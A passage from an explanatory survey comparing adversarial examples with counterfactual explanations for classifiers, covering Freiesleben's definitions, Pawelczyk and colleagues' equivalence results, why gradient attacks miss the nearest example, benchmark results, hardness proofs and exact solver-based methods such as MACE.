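Freiesleben wants a distinction that does not depend on anyone's intentions. Purpose cannot provide it, he argues, because purposes overlap: an applicant may want a counterfactual in order to deceive the bank, and an attacker may prefer realistic inputs because they attract less attention. He therefore defines both terms from the classifier f, a distance d, a limit ε > 0 and the true labels of inputs:

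- x′ is an *alternative* to x if f(x′) ≠ f(x).
- x′ is an *ε-alternative* to x if it is an alternative and d(x′, x) < ε.
- c is a *counterfactual* to x if d(c, x) is minimal subject to f(c) ≠ f(x).
- x′ is *misclassified* if f(x′) differs from the true label of x′.
- a is an *adversarial* to x if it is an ε-alternative and misclassified.

A counterfactual explanation presents a counterfactual in a form that a human can understand, and an adversarial example depicts an adversarial.

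In these definitions, the true label is that of the altered input, not the original. Inputs that experts disagree about, or that are too unrealistic to judge, have no true label and so cannot be adversarials. The attacker chooses the limit ε, and if it is very small, there may be no adversarials.

Freiesleben says that a counterfactual exists whenever an alternative does, but this needs a small qualification for continuous features. The bank refuses only scores strictly below zero, so an approved applicant has no nearest refused neighbour, because for any refused point, another is slightly closer to the applicant. Rounding every amount to the nearest penny removes the problem.

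Under Freiesleben's formal definitions, adversarial examples and counterfactuals overlap only where a nearest alternative is also misclassified and within ε. Later papers, including one by Pawelczyk and colleagues, often report that his account makes adversarials a subset of counterfactuals, and Freiesleben himself loosely describes them as special cases of more distant, misclassified counterfactuals. But an adversarial can fall outside the counterfactuals as he defines them. Suppose an attack moves the refused applicant to (2, 1.5), at an L2 distance of 1.41, and people with that profile usually default. The approval is then an error, so with ε = 1.5 the point is an adversarial. It is not a counterfactual, because (1.6, 1.3) is closer.

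### The perfect classifier and the invented pets

Freiesleben's main argument is a thought experiment about an image classifier that gives the right label to every input that has one. Nobody can fool this classifier, so it has no adversarial examples. But it still has counterfactuals. For a picture of a 3, a search might return a similar-looking picture of a 9, which the classifier correctly labels a 9. If counterfactuals can exist without adversarial examples, the two terms don't mean the same thing.

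The argument holds if an adversarial example has to be an error. Freiesleben defends this premise by pointing out that a correctly classified input would be useless for attacking a system. Someone who defines adversarial examples by the size or realism of the change can reject the premise, and the thought experiment gives them no further reason to accept it.

In a harder case, a bank correctly refuses a loan to an applicant who would default, but approves her when she falsely declares two more pets. The number of pets has no bearing on repayment, so someone with her finances who really had two more pets would also default, and the approval is an error. The altered application is an adversarial example if adding two pets changes the input by no more than ε. It is also a counterfactual explanation if no smaller change would have got her approved.

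Now suppose the bank was wrong to refuse her because she would have repaid. Her lie then produces the correct decision, so the altered application is no longer an adversarial example under the definition, even though she deceived the bank in the same way. An honest applicant with the same finances who really owned those pets would submit an identical form. The definition therefore identifies classifier errors rather than dishonest applicants.

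Freiesleben's definition of an adversarial example also requires someone to know the correct decision. Browne and Swift argue that when an institution uses predictions to grant loans or bail, the prediction determines the outcome, so there is no independent truth to check it against. If they are right, no loan application can be an adversarial example in Freiesleben's sense, including the one he uses himself. Repayment provides a partial check, because a bank can see which approved applicants default, but it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

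Freiesleben accepts that true labels are often expensive or unknown. As a possible alternative to relying on them, he suggests treating adversarial examples as small changes to causally irrelevant features that unjustly alter the decision. The pets in the loan example fit this description well. Applying it to loans requires at least some knowledge of what causes repayment, and a causal model may not be the right way to describe pixels.

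Gradient attacks such as DeepFool don't use the true label of the altered input, yet they reliably find errors in images. Freiesleben's explanation is that training images fill only a tiny part of a very large space, and that images of different classes lie far apart. A nearby input with a different label is therefore probably in a region where the classifier had no training data, so the label is unreliable. Tabular data usually has fewer features with simpler relationships between them, and counterfactual methods often add constraints that keep the result close to real data. The same search can therefore produce mostly errors in one setting and mostly correct decisions in another.

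### How near a counterfactual has to be

Freiesleben regards proximity as the less important of his two distinctions. An attacker can use an input that is slightly further away than necessary, and may even prefer one, because adversarial examples further from the decision boundary transfer better to other models. But he argues that extra distance can make an explanation misleading. For example, the nearest approved version of a woman's application might change only her salary, while a slightly more distant one also changes her gender. If the bank shows her the second version, she will think her gender counted against her, even though changing it made no difference.

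A short argument supports him for most distances. Returning one changed feature to its original value reduces the L0, L1 and L2 distances. If the new decision still held after that, the result would be a closer counterfactual, so the first one was not the nearest. A nearest counterfactual under these distances therefore contains no unnecessary changes. L∞ does not guarantee this, because it measures only the largest change.

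Freiesleben goes further and says that unless a counterfactual is as close as possible, it shows only a sufficient condition for a different decision, not a necessary one. But even the nearest counterfactual does not generally show that a change was necessary. Under L1, the refused applicant's nearest approved point has £12,500 more in savings, but £16,667 more in income would also have been enough.

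Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, make the distinction precise. They call part of an input a necessary reason for a decision if every possible change to exactly that part would alter the decision. Their example is a classifier that chooses an outing from the temperature and a friend's favourite activity. If the weather is mild and the friend likes climbing, it chooses the mountain. For the same friend, it chooses the beach in hot weather and the cinema in freezing weather, so "mild" is a necessary reason for choosing the mountain. If the weather is freezing and the friend likes reading, it chooses the cinema. Hot weather would change that choice to the beach, so there is a counterfactual that changes a single feature. But mild weather would not change the choice, so "freezing" is not a necessary reason, and neither is any other part of the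 input.

Amgoud and Cooper find that nearly all existing counterfactual methods give sufficient reasons for a particular input. They do not discuss adversarial examples, but their result weakens one argument for the proximity requirement. Choosing the nearest counterfactual rules out irrelevant changes if the distance measure is right, but it does not turn a sufficient reason into a necessary one.

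The requirement also excludes much of what researchers call counterfactuals. DiCE may suggest ten alternative changes to one person, and at most one of them can be the nearest unless there are ties. Wachter and colleagues themselves thought several diverse suggestions would often be more useful than the closest one. Freiesleben replies that such suggestions may be relevant explanations without being real counterfactuals.

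### Realism and imperceptibility as alternatives

Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Example-Based Explanations*, return to the idea of possible worlds. They define both kinds of altered input by three conditions, the first two of which are shared. The input must lie within a distance δ of the original, and the classifier must give the target class the highest probability. The third condition concerns fidelity, which is the input's probability density under the distribution that produced the real data. This density must be at least ε for a counterfactual and at most ε for an adversarial example. Neither has to be the nearest input that meets its conditions, and a counterfactual may well be further from the original than an adversarial example.

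Nobody knows the true distribution of natural images, so Vaeth and colleagues train a generative model to approximate it. They then estimate how many more bits the model needs to encode the altered image than the original. A realistic altered image should need about as many bits as the original, while an adversarial one should need many more.

This criterion requires no true labels, but it tests whether an input is realistic, not whether the classifier is right about it. An application with two extra pets looks ordinary, so it would count as a counterfactual even if approving it were a bad mistake. If an applicant has a very unusual profile, every application close to hers may also be rare. She would then have adversarial examples but no counterfactuals, even if the bank decided all those applications correctly. Freiesleben adds that the dangerous adversarial examples are realistic inputs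 that the classifier has not seen.

Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, distinguish adversarial examples from counterfactual explanations by whether the change is imperceptible, and explicitly reject misclassification as the criterion. They needed a practical rule because their training method obtains both from a single gradient search. An intermediate point of the search counts as an adversarial example if every feature has changed by less than ε, and they keep the most altered point that qualifies. The counterfactual is finished once the classifier gives the target class a high enough probability.

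The rule does not require the decision to change. In the bank example, a search along the gradient passes through (1.3, 0.9), where no feature has changed by more than 0.4 and the bank still refuses. With ε = 0.5, this point qualifies as an adversarial example, although for Freiesleben it is not even an alternative. This is harmless when choosing training data, where the aim is to teach the classifier to keep its original label despite small changes. As a general definition, though, the rule would include many inputs that leave the classifier's decision unchanged.

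The table shows whether each criterion makes an altered input an adversarial example, assuming that all five are within the overall distance limit.

| Altered input | Misclassified | Unrealistic | Every change below ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph with invisible noise, now mislabelled | yes | usually | yes |
| A 3 visibly redrawn as a 9 and labelled 9 | no | no | no |
| Two invented pets, applicant would default | yes | no | depends on ε |
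| £100 more income, correctly approved | no | no | yes |
| Correct approval of a very rare profile | no | yes | depends on ε |

The criteria largely agree on the two image cases but disagree on the loans. Misclassification is the best criterion for finding and correcting a classifier's errors, because it is the only one that refers to errors, but applying it requires someone to find out the right answer.

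### What the theorems prove

Pawelczyk and colleagues approach the question by comparing what the algorithms return. They assume a score that is linear near the input and measure changes in L2. For the penalty method of Wachter and colleagues the change is m·w / (λ + ‖w‖²), where m is the missing score. For the Carlini-Wagner attack it is c·w until the applicant reaches the boundary. Both changes point along w, so up to that point the two outputs are exactly this far apart:

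| m / (λ + ‖w‖²) − c | · ‖w‖

For the bank, with λ = 1 and c = 0.2, the distance is |5/26 − 0.2| × 5, or about 0.038. It shrinks to zero if λ approaches zero and c equals m/‖w‖², which is 0.2 here. As λ approaches zero, the distance between the penalty method's output and DeepFool's approaches |s| / ‖w‖, where s is the target score, so the two outputs agree if the target is zero. With a target of 0.5, the penalty method ends 0.1 beyond DeepFool's point.

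The published 2022 version states these conditions correctly. The faulty weight ‖w‖² / (‖w‖² − 1), which leaves the bank's applicant 0.2 points short, appears only in an October 2021 preprint. Even there, Pawelczyk and colleagues noted that the weight is negative when ‖w‖² is below 1, and so would reward distance instead of penalising it.

Their two theorems for gradient methods do not state the exact distance between the outputs. They give an upper limit on it, which can be extremely loose. The limit for the Carlini-Wagner comparison is ‖w‖ multiplied by the norm of the matrix

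(m/λ) · (I − wwᵀ / (λ + ‖w‖²)) − cI

The norm measures the most the matrix can stretch a vector in any direction, including directions at right angles to w, in which neither method moves. In the bank example with λ = 1 and c = 0.2, the norm is 4.8 and the limit is 24, while the true distance is 0.038. As λ approaches zero, the limit grows without bound even though the outputs converge. Pawelczyk and colleagues report that no measured distance exceeded its limit on real data, which is only weak evidence of similarity because the limits are so loose. The exact formula is much better evidence, but it applies only to linear scores.

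Pawelczyk and colleagues also compare two methods that search for realistic inputs. Both use an encoder, which compresses an input into a short list of numbers called a code, and a decoder, which turns codes back into inputs. C-CHVAE, a counterfactual method, looks for the smallest change to the code that alters the decision on the decoded input. The natural adversarial example method of Zhao, Dua and Singh does the same to find realistic attacks. Pawelczyk and colleagues prove that the two objectives are identical if the methods share an encoder and decoder and no features are protected from change. The proof only requires substituting one method's symbols for the other's.

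Another result bounds the distance between the two outputs. If the decoder stretches distances by a factor of at most L, and the searches succeed within radii r₁ and r₂ of the original code, the outputs are at most L(r₁ + r₂) apart. This bound holds for any two points within those radii, even on opposite sides of the original, so it does not show that the two searches find similar points.

Natural adversarial examples are a problem for the fidelity criterion. Zhao and colleagues designed their attack to produce realistic inputs, so when it fully succeeds, its outputs are also counterfactuals under Vaeth and colleagues' definition.

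### What the experiments found

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested the methods on three datasets. The task in Adult is to predict whether each of 48,842 people earns more than $50,000 a year. The task in COMPAS is to decide whether to grant bail to each of 10,000 criminal defendants. German Credit contains 1,000 credit applications. For each dataset they trained a logistic regression, which has a linear score, and a small neural network. They ran every method on the people in the test data who had received the unfavourable decision, and allowed all features to change.

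The main measure was the Spearman rank correlation between the changes that an attack and a counterfactual method made to the same person's features. A value of 1 means the two sets of changes rank the features in the same order, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. In the table, "gradient pairs" compares the method of Wachter and colleagues with the Carlini-Wagner attack and DeepFool, in that order. "Realistic pair" compares C-CHVAE with natural adversarial examples. "Mixed pairs" gives the range for the three combinations of an attack of one type with a counterfactual method of the other.

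| Dataset and classifier | Gradient pairs | Realistic pair | Mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 0.88, 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.57–0.68 |
| COMPAS, neural network | 0.93, 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.65–0.71 |
| Adult, logistic regression | 0.95, 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.80–0.86 |
| Adult, neural network | 0.92, 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.63–0.74 |
| German Credit, logistic regression | 0.92, 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.44–0.57 |
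| German Credit, neural network | 0.98, 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.71–0.72 |

In every row, methods that share a technique agree more than methods that do not. Pawelczyk and colleagues give the agreement within a type as 0.90 to 1.00, but that range includes only the highest correlation for each counterfactual method. The full range within a type is 0.88 to 1.00, compared with 0.44 to 0.86 across types. A method's technique therefore predicts its output well. The study does not report how closely the two counterfactual methods agreed with each other, or how closely attacks of different types agreed, so it cannot show whether a method's purpose also affects its output.

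Some of the high correlations follow from the set-up. When the score is linear and distance is measured in L2, all the gradient methods should move along w, so the correlation for logistic regression should be exactly 1. The observed values of 0.88 to 0.95 probably reflect implementation details, such as limits on feature values or searches that stop early. For the realistic pair, the researchers ran both methods on the same encoder and decoder, although Zhao and colleagues had trained their own kind of generative model. The correlations of 0.90 to 1.00 therefore show how similarly two search procedures solve the same problem.

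Rank correlation also ignores the size of a change. The bank still refuses the applicant after a change of (0.3, 0.4) but grants the loan after a change of (0.6, 0.8), yet the correlation between the two changes is 1. Pawelczyk and colleagues therefore also counted how often two outputs were almost the same point, and found more such matches between methods of the same type.

### Same outputs, different concepts

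If two methods return the same point, everything that depends only on the point is also the same, including its distance from the original, its plausibility and how a retrained model classifies it. A bank that distrusts DeepFool's output as advice should therefore distrust the same output from a counterfactual method. This is the most important consequence of Pawelczyk and colleagues' work, and it holds however adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations are defined.

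These results do not show whether the two concepts are the same. The experiments did not check the true labels of the altered inputs, so nobody knows how many of the attacks' outputs the models misclassified. In the bank example, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack both return (1.6, 1.3). Whether approving that applicant is a mistake depends on whether people with that profile usually repay. Neither algorithm uses this information, so their agreement does not show that the concepts are the same.

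Pawelczyk and colleagues end by asking how a decision maker could tell an attack from a counterfactual explanation, and whether banks that issue such explanations are tricking their own models. The bank cannot answer either question from the altered input alone. It would have to check whether the applicant's circumstances really changed, and whether the changed features are relevant to repayment. If an applicant is advised to save more, following the advice may lead to a sound loan. An applicant advised to declare more pets learns how to exploit the bank, but the bank also learns of a fault that it can correct.

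Freiesleben concludes that methods for finding counterfactuals can also produce adversarial examples, but that using attacks to find counterfactuals can be problematic because a step along the gradient may not lead to the nearest alternative. He considers the gradient search of Wachter and colleagues conceptually unproblematic, although it has a similar weakness. Wachter and colleagues started their search from several random points and kept the best result because a single run could stop at a local minimum, a point better than those around it but not the best overall. By Freiesleben's strict definition, the output of either kind of method is a counterfactual only if no closer input changes the decision, and a gradient search on a curved boundary does not guarantee this.

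## Why an adversarial search can miss the nearest example

A gradient search examines only the points along its path. Whether it is used for an attack or an explanation, it can stop at a valid input even when a much closer one lies in another direction.

### From local information to an upper bound

The argument has three premises:

1. The search uses local information. At each point it computes the score and the gradient, which describe the classifier only near that point.
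2. The inputs that would receive the other decision generally do not form a convex set. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its members stays inside it. A linear score approves a convex set of applicants, but a neural network can approve several separate groups, or one group with dents in its edge.
3. In a convex set, a point that no small move can bring closer to the original is the closest point of all. In a non-convex set it may be only a local minimum, with a closer point somewhere else.

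A search can therefore stop at a local minimum with no sign that a nearer example exists. The distance it finds is only an upper bound on the smallest distance.

*Fairness Through Robustness* (2020) uses such bounds to compare how close different groups of people lie to a classifier's boundary. The boundary of a deep network is too complicated and non-convex to measure directly, so the study uses the distances that DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack return. Because these distances are upper bounds, an attack could return an average of 1.5 for one group and 1.2 for another even if the true averages are in the opposite order.

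### A network with one input

A network with a single input and one ReLU unit is enough to show the problem:

f(x) = x − 3 + 8·max(0, −x − 0.5)

Suppose the classifier approves an input when its score is zero or more, and the search starts at x = 0, where the score is −3. To the right of −0.5, the unit outputs zero, so the score is x − 3, which reaches zero at x = 3. To the left of −0.5, the score is −7x − 7, which reaches zero at x = −1. The nearest approved input is x = −1, at a distance of 1.

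The slope at the starting point, x = 0, is +1, so the gradient points right. The score there is −3 and must rise by 3 to change the decision. DeepFool divides 3 by the slope, moves 3 units to the right, where the decision changes, and reports a distance of 3. Moving left would first lower the score to −3.5 at x = −0.5, then raise it steeply. A search that follows the slope from 0 never crosses this dip.

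Other attacks also miss the approval at x = −1. Projected gradient descent with a budget of 2 climbs to x = 2, where the score is −1, and finds no approval, although x = −1 is well within the budget. With the Carlini-Wagner loss and c = 10, gradient descent in small steps from 0 settles at x = 3, where the sum it minimises is 9, even though the sum is only 1 at x = −1.

Random restarts help. If the search starts at a point drawn uniformly from [−1, 1], it goes left whenever that point is below −0.5, which happens a quarter of the time, and DeepFool then reaches −1 in one step. Ten independent restarts have about a 94 per cent chance of finding the nearer boundary at least once. But they do not prove that −1 is the nearest approved input, because the search has not checked the points in between. A person can check them from the formula, which shows that both straight pieces of the score stay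 below zero everywhere between −1 and 1. That proof uses the whole function, and it is short only because the function has two pieces.

The error has no upper limit. The network x − 100 + 202·max(0, −x − 0.5) also switches at −1, but its other boundary is at 100, and DeepFool returns 100 when started at 0. Therefore, no fixed correction factor can make DeepFool's answer safe for every network.

### The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack

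DeepFool can miss the nearest input even when the approved set is convex. If the bank counts savings above £10,000 at half weight, the approved applicants form a convex set, yet DeepFool returns a change of length 1.158 where 1.109 would do. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, trace this kind of error to two features of DeepFool: nothing in its steps draws it back towards the original input, and it stops as soon as the class changes. Their own attack, known as FAB, changes both:

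1. Linearise the score at the current point, which gives a straight approximate boundary.
2. Find the point on this boundary nearest to the current point, and the point on it nearest to the original input.
3. Move to a weighted average of the two. On small images the second gets at most a tenth of the weight.
4. If the class has changed, record the distance, move a tenth of the way back towards the original, and repeat.

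In the bank example, the first step leads to (1.6, 1.3), as it does for DeepFool. The approximate boundary there is the line 3a + 2b = 8. The nearest point on it to the current position is (1.738, 1.392), which is where DeepFool ends. The nearest point on it to the original applicant is (1.923, 1.115), which happens to be the true answer. FAB cannot simply jump there, because on a real network the linear approximation is reliable only near the current point. With a weight of 0.1 it moves to (1.757, 1.365), at a distance of 1.149. It then steps back and repeats, and after ten more rounds the distance is 1.110. (This calculation leaves out a small overshoot that Croce and Hein add to each step.)

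These improvements refine an answer near one part of the boundary but do not lead to a different part. On the one-input network, FAB also goes from 0 to 3, steps back to 2.7 and returns to 3. Only a restart can take it to another part of the boundary. FAB restarts at half the best distance found so far, which here is either 1.5 or −1.5, and from −1.5 it finds the boundary at −1.

Croce and Hein compared FAB with other attacks on six networks trained on handwritten digits or small colour photographs. At five distance limits per network, they counted the images that each network still classified correctly under attack. If one attack caused a misclassification within the limit and another did not, the second attack missed an adversarial example. Under L2, the networks correctly classified an average of 56 per cent of images against DeepFool, 45 per cent against both the Carlini-Wagner attack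 and projected gradient descent, and 36 per cent against FAB with 100 restarts. In the worst of the 30 settings, DeepFool's figure was 91 percentage points above that of the best attack. Croce and Hein conclude that attacks "sometimes drastically overestimate" the smallest change.

This evidence compares attacks only with one another, and even the best attack may have missed closer inputs, so the comparison can understate the error but not overstate it. FAB was not always the best, as projected gradient descent did slightly better on larger photographs under L2 and L∞.

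A search can also fail because of numerical rounding. In one of Croce and Hein's experiments, a defended classifier seemed very robust because it still labelled 90 per cent of photographs correctly under projected gradient descent. They then divided all its scores by a million. This doesn't move the decision boundary, but the same attack now left only 13 per cent of images correctly classified, or 2.5 per cent with a larger step. The original scores were so large that the gradient of the loss had rounded to zero, which gave the attack no direction to follow. FAB left only 0.3 per cent correctly classified without any rescaling. Its steps depend on the score divided by the score's own gradient, so a common factor cancels out.

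### Gaps measured against a proven minimum

Only a comparison with the exact minimum distance can show how far attacks overshoot. Carlini and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in 2017. They took ten images of handwritten digits and targeted each of the nine wrong labels for every image, which gave 90 cases per network and distance metric. An exact solver started from the Carlini-Wagner result and narrowed down the smallest distance to within 0.001.

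On an ordinary network with 72 hidden units, the minimum distance under L∞ was on average 12 per cent smaller than the attack's distance. A second network had gone through adversarial training, learning from altered images as well as ordinary ones. On that network, the solver finished 81 cases under L∞, again with an average gap of 12 per cent, and 64 under L1, with an average gap of 6 per cent. It finished only six L1 cases on the ordinary network, too few for a useful average.

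The individual gaps of 30 or 40 per cent matter more for the local-minimum argument. In those cases, the attack changed the image 43 to 67 per cent more than necessary. Carlini and colleagues examined the worst cases and found that gradient descent had first moved away from the nearest example and then converged to a worse local minimum. When they first moved the image a small step towards the known nearest example, gradient descent converged to it. Random steps did not help much, whereas a quarter of random starts succeed in the one-input network. The difference is probably because a digit has 784 pixels, so a random direction is rarely a good one.

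When the attack missed the nearest example by a wide margin for one target label, it often did so for other target labels on the same image. For the digit 9 on the adversarially trained network, the minima under L∞ were 21 to 47 per cent smaller than the attack's results.

An adversarial search that ends in a local minimum can still give a good result. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes ten runs of one attack on the same image that ended in two different minima at similar distances from the original. Someone who ran the attack once could not tell which minimum they had reached, but the difference in distance would be small.

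Marro and Lombardi (2023) ran a larger comparison in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*. They used the exact solver MIPVerify on about 2,250 digits and as many small colour photographs, with nine small networks for each kind of image. The table shows how far each attack overshot the L∞ minimum on average, in the slower and more careful of their two main settings.

| Attack | Digits | Photographs |
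|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 44% | 32% |
| DeepFool | 22% | 6% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 18% | 11% |
| Projected gradient descent | 11% | 19% |
| Best result from a pool of seven | 4.1% | 2.2% |

In the table, DeepFool is the best single attack on photographs but one of the worst on digits, so an attack's success on one kind of data is weak evidence of how it will do on another. Taking the best of seven results for each image works much better than any single attack, evidently because the searches get stuck in different places.

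These figures probably make the attacks look somewhat better than they are. Marro and Lombardi left out the cases in which the solver had not proved a minimum, about 12 per cent of the digits and 16 per cent of the photographs. Their networks also had only 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, and the ones for photographs classified only 32 to 56 per cent of them correctly.

### Benchmarks on larger networks

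Exact solvers are too slow for large networks, so recent benchmarks record the smallest distance that any attack found for each image and score every attack against these records. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks this way, allowing each up to 2,000 passes through the network per image. No attack scored 100 per cent, which would have meant matching the record on every image. On small photographs, the best attack for each distance measure scored between 93 and 98 per cent. DeepFool scored between 32 and 47 per cent, a poor result compared with its 6 per cent overshoot on Marro and Lombardi's tiny networks.

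An attack's low score can be partly due to its implementation. One version of the APGD attack scored 91 per cent under L1, while the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox scored about 26 per cent because its default settings used the allowance for extra restarts before trying smaller distances. A downloaded attack may therefore return a distant example because of how it was implemented rather than because of the shape of the boundary.

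The score depends on how far the attack's distance for each image falls below the largest record in the whole set, so it is not a percentage of distance. Suppose the largest record is 10 and another image has a record of 2. An attack that returns 2.08 for that image scores (10 − 2.08) / (10 − 2), or 99 per cent, although its distance is 4 per cent above the record.

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) combined several attacks and worked out how many passes to give each. They chose the combination using 17 defended networks and tested it on 13 others. With 12,000 passes per image, it scored at least 98 per cent on all 13 under all four distances. It matched or beat AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks, on all 13 networks under L1, on 12 under L2 and on 10 under L∞. On one network for large photographs, AutoAttack scored 93.7 per cent under L2 and the new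 combination scored 98.4.

The best current combinations come very close to the best result of any known attack. This doesn't show how close they come to the true minimum, because the record itself comes from attacks. On the one-input network, DeepFool, projected gradient descent and the Carlini-Wagner attack can all start at 0 and report 3. The record would then be 3 and each attack would score 100 per cent, even though the nearest approved input is at a distance of 1. Scionis and colleagues reduce this risk with random restarts and by steering some runs towards particular wrong classes. They cannot remove it, and they describe their index as relative to the pool of attacks.

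### Whether a small average gap is enough

An error of 2 to 4 per cent hardly matters for measuring the robustness of an image classifier. Marro and Lombardi found that the pool's distance was within 1/255 of the minimum for 80 per cent of digits and 98 per cent of photographs, and 1/255 is the smallest change that an ordinary stored image can hold. The overshoot was also predictable. For each network, they fitted a formula that turns the pool's distance into a cautious estimate, meant to exceed the true minimum in only 1 per cent of cases. On new images from the same data, the estimate exceeded the minimum in 0.9 to 1.3 per cent of cases for all but one network, where the rate was 4 per cent under the faster settings.

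Fitting such a correction formula requires exact minima for the network in question. These are available for small networks, where the correction is least needed. Applying a correction fitted on a small network to a large one assumes that attacks get stuck equally often on both, and DeepFool's results give reason to doubt that.

In *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) also note that heuristic methods for finding explanations often end in local minima, but that the resulting explanations are often useful anyway. They suggest that researchers stop insisting on the best counterfactual and accept one with reasonable properties.

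Whether a gradient search is enough depends on what the bank tells the applicant. The bank can say "You would have been approved with £12,500 more in savings" if the counterfactual is valid, however it was found. But "You needed at least £12,500 more" means that £12,500 is the minimum, which a gradient search on a network cannot establish. A low average gap between the search's results and the true minimum doesn't justify the claim either, because the large errors tend to recur on the same inputs.

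### How hard the exact problem is

There are mathematical reasons to expect that no fast method always finds the nearest example. Computer scientists call a method fast, or polynomial-time, if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if a fast method can check a proposed proof of "yes". It is NP-complete if, in addition, a fast method for solving it would yield one for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no fast method can solve an NP-complete problem, an assumption written P ≠ NP.

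Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking linear properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Marro and Lombardi extended this to attacks, showing that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input of another class within distance ε of a given input. Their result covers inputs stored with fixed precision, such as images. Finding the smallest distance is at least as hard, because knowing it would answer the question for every ε.

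The proof uses ReLU networks to compute logical formulas. In a simplified version, every input is 0 or 1, for false or true. The clause "A or B or C" becomes 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c), which is 0 if all three are false and 1 otherwise. To require all m clauses, the network adds their values and outputs max(0, total − (m − 1)), which is 1 only if every clause holds. The search starts from the input with every variable false and allows an L∞ distance of 1, so any variable may change. If the output at the starting input is 0, an input with output 1 exists exactly when some assignment makes the formula true. Deciding whether such a formula can be true is an NP-complete problem, so a fast and reliable attack would solve it.

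The same result explains why confirming an adversarial example is easier than ruling one out. One run of the network confirms a successful attack, but proving that no adversarial example exists within ε is coNP-complete, and researchers do not expect every such case to have a short proof. Training a robust network is probably harder still. Marro and Lombardi show that choosing weights so that a network has no adversarial example near even one given input belongs to a class of problems that most researchers believe goes beyond NP.

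Finding the nearest example is easier for some classifiers. Artelt and colleagues collected the known results, most of which assume yes-or-no features. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as an NP-complete one.

| Classifier | Finding the nearest counterfactual |
|---|---|
| Single linear score | polynomial time |
| Single decision tree | polynomial time |
| ReLU network | NP-complete |
| Several linear classifiers combined | NP-complete |
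| Many decision trees combined | NP-hard |
| Single linear score, if a ReLU network must also judge the result plausible | NP-complete |

The nearest adversarial example can sometimes be found efficiently even when the classes are not convex. A 1-nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example, and its classes can have very irregular shapes. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) gives a polynomial-time method for finding the exact smallest L2 change that alters the label. For each training example of another class, the inputs closer to it than to any example of the original class form a convex set, so a standard method can find the point in that set nearest the original input. The nearest of these points across all the sets is the answer. There are at most as many sets as training examples. A ReLU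 network also divides its inputs into convex pieces, but usually far too many to check one by one.

Guaranteeing even a nearly minimal distance can be computationally hard. Artelt and colleagues cite a 2018 theorem by Weng and colleagues about ReLU networks with n neurons and L1 distance. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a distance within a factor of about ln n of the minimum. With 1,000 neurons, ln n is about 7. The theorem concerns the worst case, so an algorithm could still overshoot the minimum by an average of only a few per cent on ordinary networks.

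Artelt and colleagues prove a limit that looks far more severe. It concerns the total that Wachter and colleagues minimise, which is the squared prediction error plus a weighted penalty for changing the input. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, combined decision trees and nearest-neighbour models, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a total within even an exponential factor of the best one, again unless P = NP.

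The exponential factor in the theorem has to come from the prediction error rather than the distance to the counterfactual. The theorem assumes yes-or-no features. If distance is the number of features changed and there are d features, every change has a distance between 1 and d, so any valid counterfactual is at most d times as far away as the nearest. The hard part is therefore getting the desired prediction, which a bank can usually do by looking up an applicant whom its model has approved.

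The theorem also does not settle the question for continuous features such as income, as Artelt and colleagues say. Results for yes-or-no features do not necessarily carry over. For example, their survey lists the search problem for nearest-neighbour classifiers as NP-complete for binary inputs but solvable in polynomial time for continuous inputs under L2. For gradient-based counterfactual methods, which work on continuous features, they conclude that it remains unclear how close to optimal the explanations are.

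All these results concern the worst network and input of a given size. They rule out a fast method that works every time, but a slow method may still finish on a particular case. The solver that Carlini and colleagues used finished more than twice as many L∞ cases on the adversarially trained network as on the ordinary one, although both had the same number of units.

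## Methods that prove an example is the nearest

An exact method may be slow, but when it finishes, it proves that no valid input is much nearer than the one it found, which a gradient search cannot do. Let U be the distance to the valid input the method found, which anyone can confirm by measuring the change and running the classifier. Let L be a distance within which the method has proved that no valid input exists. The distance to the nearest counterfactual must then lie between L and U. If U − L is smaller than a tolerance chosen in advance, the input at distance U is the nearest up to that tolerance, and the method has given a proximity guarantee.

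Any search can supply U. L is much harder to get when features are continuous, because a proof has to cover the infinitely many inputs within a given distance. This is possible for ReLU networks because each unit is either on or off, and the score is linear for any one combination of on and off units. A solver can therefore cover all the inputs by checking a finite number of combinations.

### Binary search with a logic solver

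Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions*, introduced MACE, which writes the classifier as a logical formula and passes it to an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver. The solver takes a list of conditions on unknown numbers and either finds numbers that meet them all or proves that none exist. MACE uses it to check whether there is a valid input within a distance δ of the original. If there is, δ becomes the new upper bound U on the distance to the nearest valid input; otherwise, it becomes the new lower bound L. Each δ is halfway between the current L and U, so every query halves the gap.

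The network with one input is small enough to work through by hand. It approves x if x − 3 + 8·max(0, −x − 0.5) is zero or more, and the search starts at x = 0. DeepFool found an approved input at a distance of 3, so the upper bound U starts at 3 and the lower bound L at 0.

| Query: an approved input within | Result | L | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | found | 0 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | refuted | 0.75 | 1.5 |
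| 1.125 | found | 0.75 | 1.125 |
| 0.9375 | refuted | 0.9375 | 1.125 |

The true distance is 1, and eight more queries bring the gap below 0.001. DeepFool's poor answer only made the starting interval wider.

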